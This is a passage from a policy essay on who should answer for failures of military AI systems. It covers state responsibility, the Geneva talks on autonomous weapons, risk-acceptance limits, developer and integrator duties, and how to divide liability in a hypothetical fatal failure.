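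This reply closes much of the responsibility gap for current language models. A model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so testers can sample its behaviour before anyone relies on it. Matthias's argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning in the field, although someone would still have decided to let it. The rest of the gap consists of accidents that careful people could not have anticipated. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those, but the victims may still deserve compensation.

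### The government answers for what it accepts

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded the final say over military AI. One argument for giving it the final say is that, unlike company managers, officials answer to the public. By the same argument, officials who get the final say should answer for the results. Britain's duty holders and the American system of risk acceptance both work roughly this way.

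International law supports part of this rule. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its own organs, including its armed forces. The Hague Convention of 1907 also makes a state at war responsible for everything members of its forces do. A contract can't change this. If American forces unlawfully bombed a school because a developer's software had misread a photograph, the United States would owe reparation even if the contract made the developer liable for every error. The government could only try to recover the money from the developer afterwards.

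A state owes reparation only if it has breached the law, and an honest, reasonable mistake about a target may not be a breach. The claim usually belongs to the injured state, so a bereaved family may have to rely on its own government to pursue it. State responsibility also doesn't determine which official or company should have prevented a mistaken strike.

The rule's main weakness is that officials may not understand what they are accepting. A developer could bury a serious fault on page 180 of a test report, get an official's signature and leave the government to answer for everything. A supporter of the rule could reply that an official who doesn't understand a risk can refuse to accept it or hire someone who understands it. That is a reasonable demand if the official has enough staff and time, but it is less realistic when the government has cut its test office in half and wants new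 models within 30 days of their public release.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At its review conference in November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

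Press accounts of the outcome describe this mandate but no new statement on human responsibility. The existing expert group adopted a report containing the relevant wording by consensus on 4 September and asked the conference to endorse it. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

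An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives an idea of those measures. States, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States would also have to ensure that individuals are accountable, partly by keeping the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.

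The group's adopted report probably kept the principle of human responsibility and accountability. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, the day before the report was adopted, Armenia welcomed that the text still covered this principle. Another delegation supported the recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines (United Nations). But Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced important changes at the last minute, so the final wording may differ.

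The December draft would have had states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In September the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Manufacturing may come up again in the next two years of talks.

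Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require anyone to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology (United Nations). An investigator might need these to find out why a weapon failed.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants states to go further. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it argued that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. This is close to Sparrow's view, and it is useful as a warning against making commanders answer for systems they couldn't influence. But control exercised before launch matters too. An engineer who chose the weapon's training data months earlier may have had more influence over the strike than the officer who launched it.

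The Geneva text would do little to divide responsibility between a government and a company. Its December draft places duties on states and mentions individuals, but gives companies no duties. It covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which excludes a language model that advises an officer. It also asks states to review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how the weapon chooses targets or on its expected effects. Two small changes might each fall below that threshold, even if together they made the weapon much more dangerous.

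### Who decides how safe is safe enough

If the government answers for the risks it accepts, somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that public bodies should set this limit after democratic debate, and that engineers should then use established safety methods to show whether a system meets it. They object to AI companies both setting the limit and showing whether systems meet it.

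The argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding to make people bear it, and he thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ended with the measurement. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he compared to the risks people accept in everyday life.

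Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering without following its methods. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit derived from what society will tolerate, but they write that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set targets. They also complain that companies promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a probability. They consider general tests inadequate too, since aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general.

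Established methods would be demanding for language models. One industrial scale has four levels, based on how often a protective function fails when it is needed. At the lowest level it fails 1 to 10 percent of the time, and at the highest no more than 0.01 percent. All the versions in the invented example of the bomb-detection school would fall in the lowest level, because they answered 2 to 9 percent of prohibited requests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than 0.01 percent of the time, testers would have to make about 30,000 prohibited requests without the model answering any.

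The usual counterargument is that officials don't know enough to set such limits alone. Suppose an army of 10,000 soldiers adopts Starr's figure, so that wrong advice from its maintenance model may cause at most one death a year. Its mechanics ask the model 50,000 questions a year. The model can get 2 percent of its answers wrong if one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a death, but only 0.2 percent if one in 100 does. The official can choose the limit of one death, but needs mechanics to estimate how often bad advice causes a fatal accident, and the developer to say whether the model can achieve an error rate of 0.2 percent.

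Officials therefore need help setting the limit, but that is no reason to let the developer choose it. If a developer says it can't get the error rate below 2 percent, the official has a reason to restrict the model to low-risk questions, such as those about windscreen wipers, or not to use it. The bigger danger is that the developer also estimates how many wrong answers are fatal, and a slightly optimistic figure would make its product acceptable. Someone with no stake in the sale should check that estimate.

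I would be less strict than Khlaaf and Myers West on one point.

Supporters of a fixed limit refuse to compare an AI system with the people it assists or replaces, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. But if tired mechanics working from memory make more fatal mistakes than the model does, a fixed limit that excludes the model would lead to more deaths. The army should know how often both the mechanics and the model make fatal mistakes before it decides whether to use the model.

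A limit that a programme office sets in a classified annex is no more democratic than one set by the developer, because the public has no more say in it. The Pentagon could publish the number of deaths or injuries it is willing to risk in ordinary work such as vehicle maintenance without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

### Duties a developer can't sign away

A contract binds the parties who sign it. The soldier in the truck and the family living near a target didn't sign anything, so it is hard to see how an agreement between a developer and the Pentagon could cancel what the developer owes them. The developer also knows things about its model that others can't easily discover.

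US courts support one part of this rule, the duty to disclose, since a supplier that conceals a known danger can lose the legal defense for government-approved designs. Haddon-Cave also criticized BAE partly over disclosure. Anthropic defended another part, the duty to refuse, when it declined to supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Professional codes for engineers also commonly put public safety ahead of a client's wishes.

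The duty to disclose is the easiest to defend, because a warning takes little effort and leaves the official free to decide. The duty to test competently is less definite, because there is no settled standard for testing a language model. A company could satisfy a vague standard by running a thousand irrelevant questions. A public limit on risk would help, because the developer would then know what its tests had to show.

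The duty to refuse is the most controversial. The Pentagon can fairly object that a developer could disguise a political objection as a technical one to gain a veto over lawful operations. The duty should therefore cover only uses the system can't reliably support, and end once an independent test shows it can. Declining a sale on moral grounds would be the company's own choice, not a duty to the public.

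A developer that intends to refuse should do so before delivery, because withdrawing a model from a unit under attack may cause the deaths the developer wanted to prevent. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company held to its two prohibitions, so even an early refusal can be expensive. The government shouldn't punish companies for telling it what a model can't do if it wants their advice to be honest.

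### Following the decision to the integrator

Both rules so far assign responsibility by role, so they can miss the person who made the choice. Assigning it decision by decision is fairer to individuals and more useful for preventing another accident, because it identifies what somebody should have done differently. Thompson's position is close to this. Haddon-Cave applied a similar rule when he named individual managers, and Goussac and Boulanin want someone to answer for each decision point in an iterative project.

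A two-party division of responsibility leaves out integrators. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, write that after a failure people commonly blame either "design faults" or "user error". They place the integrator between the developers and the users, with the job of explaining each group to the other. Developers need to know how people will use the system, and users need to know what its output means.

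Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy repeatedly used the same codeword for a location, which helped American codebreakers work out that it planned to attack Midway. They attribute the repetition to poor integration, since better-trained users would have varied their codewords. The designer of a code can't prevent this mistake alone, and a radio operator may not realise that repeating a codeword is a mistake.

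Müller and colleagues focus mainly on systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war. Integrators of these systems may never learn whether the advice was good, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An integrator who connects a model to a motor pool's repair manuals has an easier job, since a mechanic can check whether the brakes work.

An integrator can change a system that neither the government nor the developer fully controls, for example by adding its own system instructions, connecting the model to a database or deciding when to install an update. It should therefore answer for how the parts work together, and for any testing needed to check this. It shouldn't have to answer for a fault in the model that the developer concealed, or for a mission that the military kept secret from it. In the Navy's drone-boat trials, it was unclear whether anyone was responsible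 for how the parts worked together.

Tracing decisions can also lead investigators to the wrong person. The last person to touch a system is often a junior technician or an operator with little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the system and its makers from blame.

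To avoid this, an investigation must also treat staffing, deadlines and the design of the approval process as decisions. In the Nimrod case, that meant examining senior officers who had cut budgets years earlier, as well as the people who signed the safety case. Such an inquiry will take longer and may still not establish how much each person contributed, so an injured family shouldn't have to wait for it to finish.

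### Paying the injured first

Joint and several liability, a rule in ordinary injury law, avoids that wait by letting a person harmed by several parties collect the full amount from any one of them. That party can then ask the others to contribute. Many US states have limited this rule, but its purpose suits co-design well because the government and the developer know what they agreed and hold the records. The family doesn't have this information, and some of the evidence may be classified.

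Space law provides a precedent for governments accepting full liability for a dangerous shared project. Under a 1972 convention, states that launch an object together are each liable for all the damage it does on the ground, without proof of fault. They can agree in advance how to divide the cost. The convention does not bind companies.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, made a related argument about war in two articles, both called *War Torts* (2016 and 2022). In the first, she pointed out that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a war crime even though the result would look like one. She argued that states should be accountable for such serious violations even when no individual is criminally liable. In the second, she proposed that states compensate civilians for harm from both lawful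 and unlawful acts of war.

Crootof's proposal would help the victims of honest mistakes, who may get nothing under the law of state responsibility. It would also give states a financial reason to choose more reliable weapons. Some people will worry that it puts a price on civilian lives and lets a rich state pay instead of taking care. But payment needn't replace a criminal investigation, and under the present rules a state often pays nothing. The greater obstacle is political, because the states that fight most wars would have to agree to pay this compensation.

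Her proposal places the cost on the state. Making the developer fully liable as well is harder to justify. A company with a small contract could face claims for an entire bombing campaign, and sensible companies might refuse the work or raise their prices. The government could promise to cover claims above a fixed amount, as US law already allows for some unusually hazardous work. The promise should exclude losses from any hazard the developer knew about and concealed, because otherwise the developer would have little reason to disclose it.

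### Two approved changes and one death

Suppose the bomb-detection school's two changes end in a death. One official approved the new system instructions, and another government office approved the new model, which was dangerous only in combination with them. An administrator at the integrator that runs the school's network then installed the model. A student borrowed an instructor's account, learned how to make a bomb and killed a bystander. The student is guilty of the killing under any rule, but the bystander's family wants to know who else must answer for it.

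If the government answers only for risks it has accepted, nobody answers for this one, because the official accepted the new instructions with the old model and no one accepted them with the new one. The rule works better if the government answers for every risk it runs, whether or not anyone accepted it. Officials would then owe the family and Congress an explanation, but they would still have to find out which office had failed.

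The developer's duties depend on what it knew. If it had noticed that the new model took instructions more literally, it should have told its customers and advised them to retest. It couldn't have tested the school's instructions if nobody had sent them. A clear warning would probably have fulfilled its duty, but if it noticed the change and said nothing, it would share the blame.

Following the decisions gives a more detailed answer.

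| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The official who approved the instructions | How the instructions affected the old model | Made the approval expire when the model changed |
| The developer's release manager | That the new model followed instructions more closely | Warned customers or delayed the release |
| The integrator's administrator | That the update would run with the school's instructions | Held back the update until someone had tested it |
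| The government test team | How to measure wrong answers to prohibited requests | Tested the combination, if anyone had asked |

The administrator who installed the updates had the last chance to prevent the combination. If the decision record required a retest and the administrator ignored that requirement, much of the blame belongs to the administrator. But an administrator who had never seen the record would have a good excuse. Investigators would then need to ask who had withheld it. That could have been a manager at the integrator or the official who filed it.

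If both main parties are liable for the full amount, the family can claim all its compensation from either one without waiting for responsibility to be divided. The developer might still raise the defense for government-approved designs, although no official had approved this combination. After the family is paid, the parties have to divide the cost between themselves.

They could try to divide responsibility by arithmetic. The two changes raised the rate of wrong answers by 7 percentage points, but how much each seems to have added depends on which is counted first. Averaging the two orders attributes 3 points to the instructions and 4 to the new model, so the government would pay 43 percent and the developer 57 percent. This treats the two changes evenly, but the developer pays the most for an improvement that may have harmed nobody else, and the integrator pays nothing for combining the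 changes.

Dividing the bill according to who neglected a duty would be fairer. The integrator should pay most if it skipped a retest it had agreed to run. The developer should pay more if it concealed the change in the model's behaviour, and the government should pay more if it never told the integrator that a retest was necessary. If all three did everything they reasonably could and the combination still failed, none of them would be at fault. The government should then pay, because it chose to run the system for a public purpose and can spread the cost among all taxpayers.
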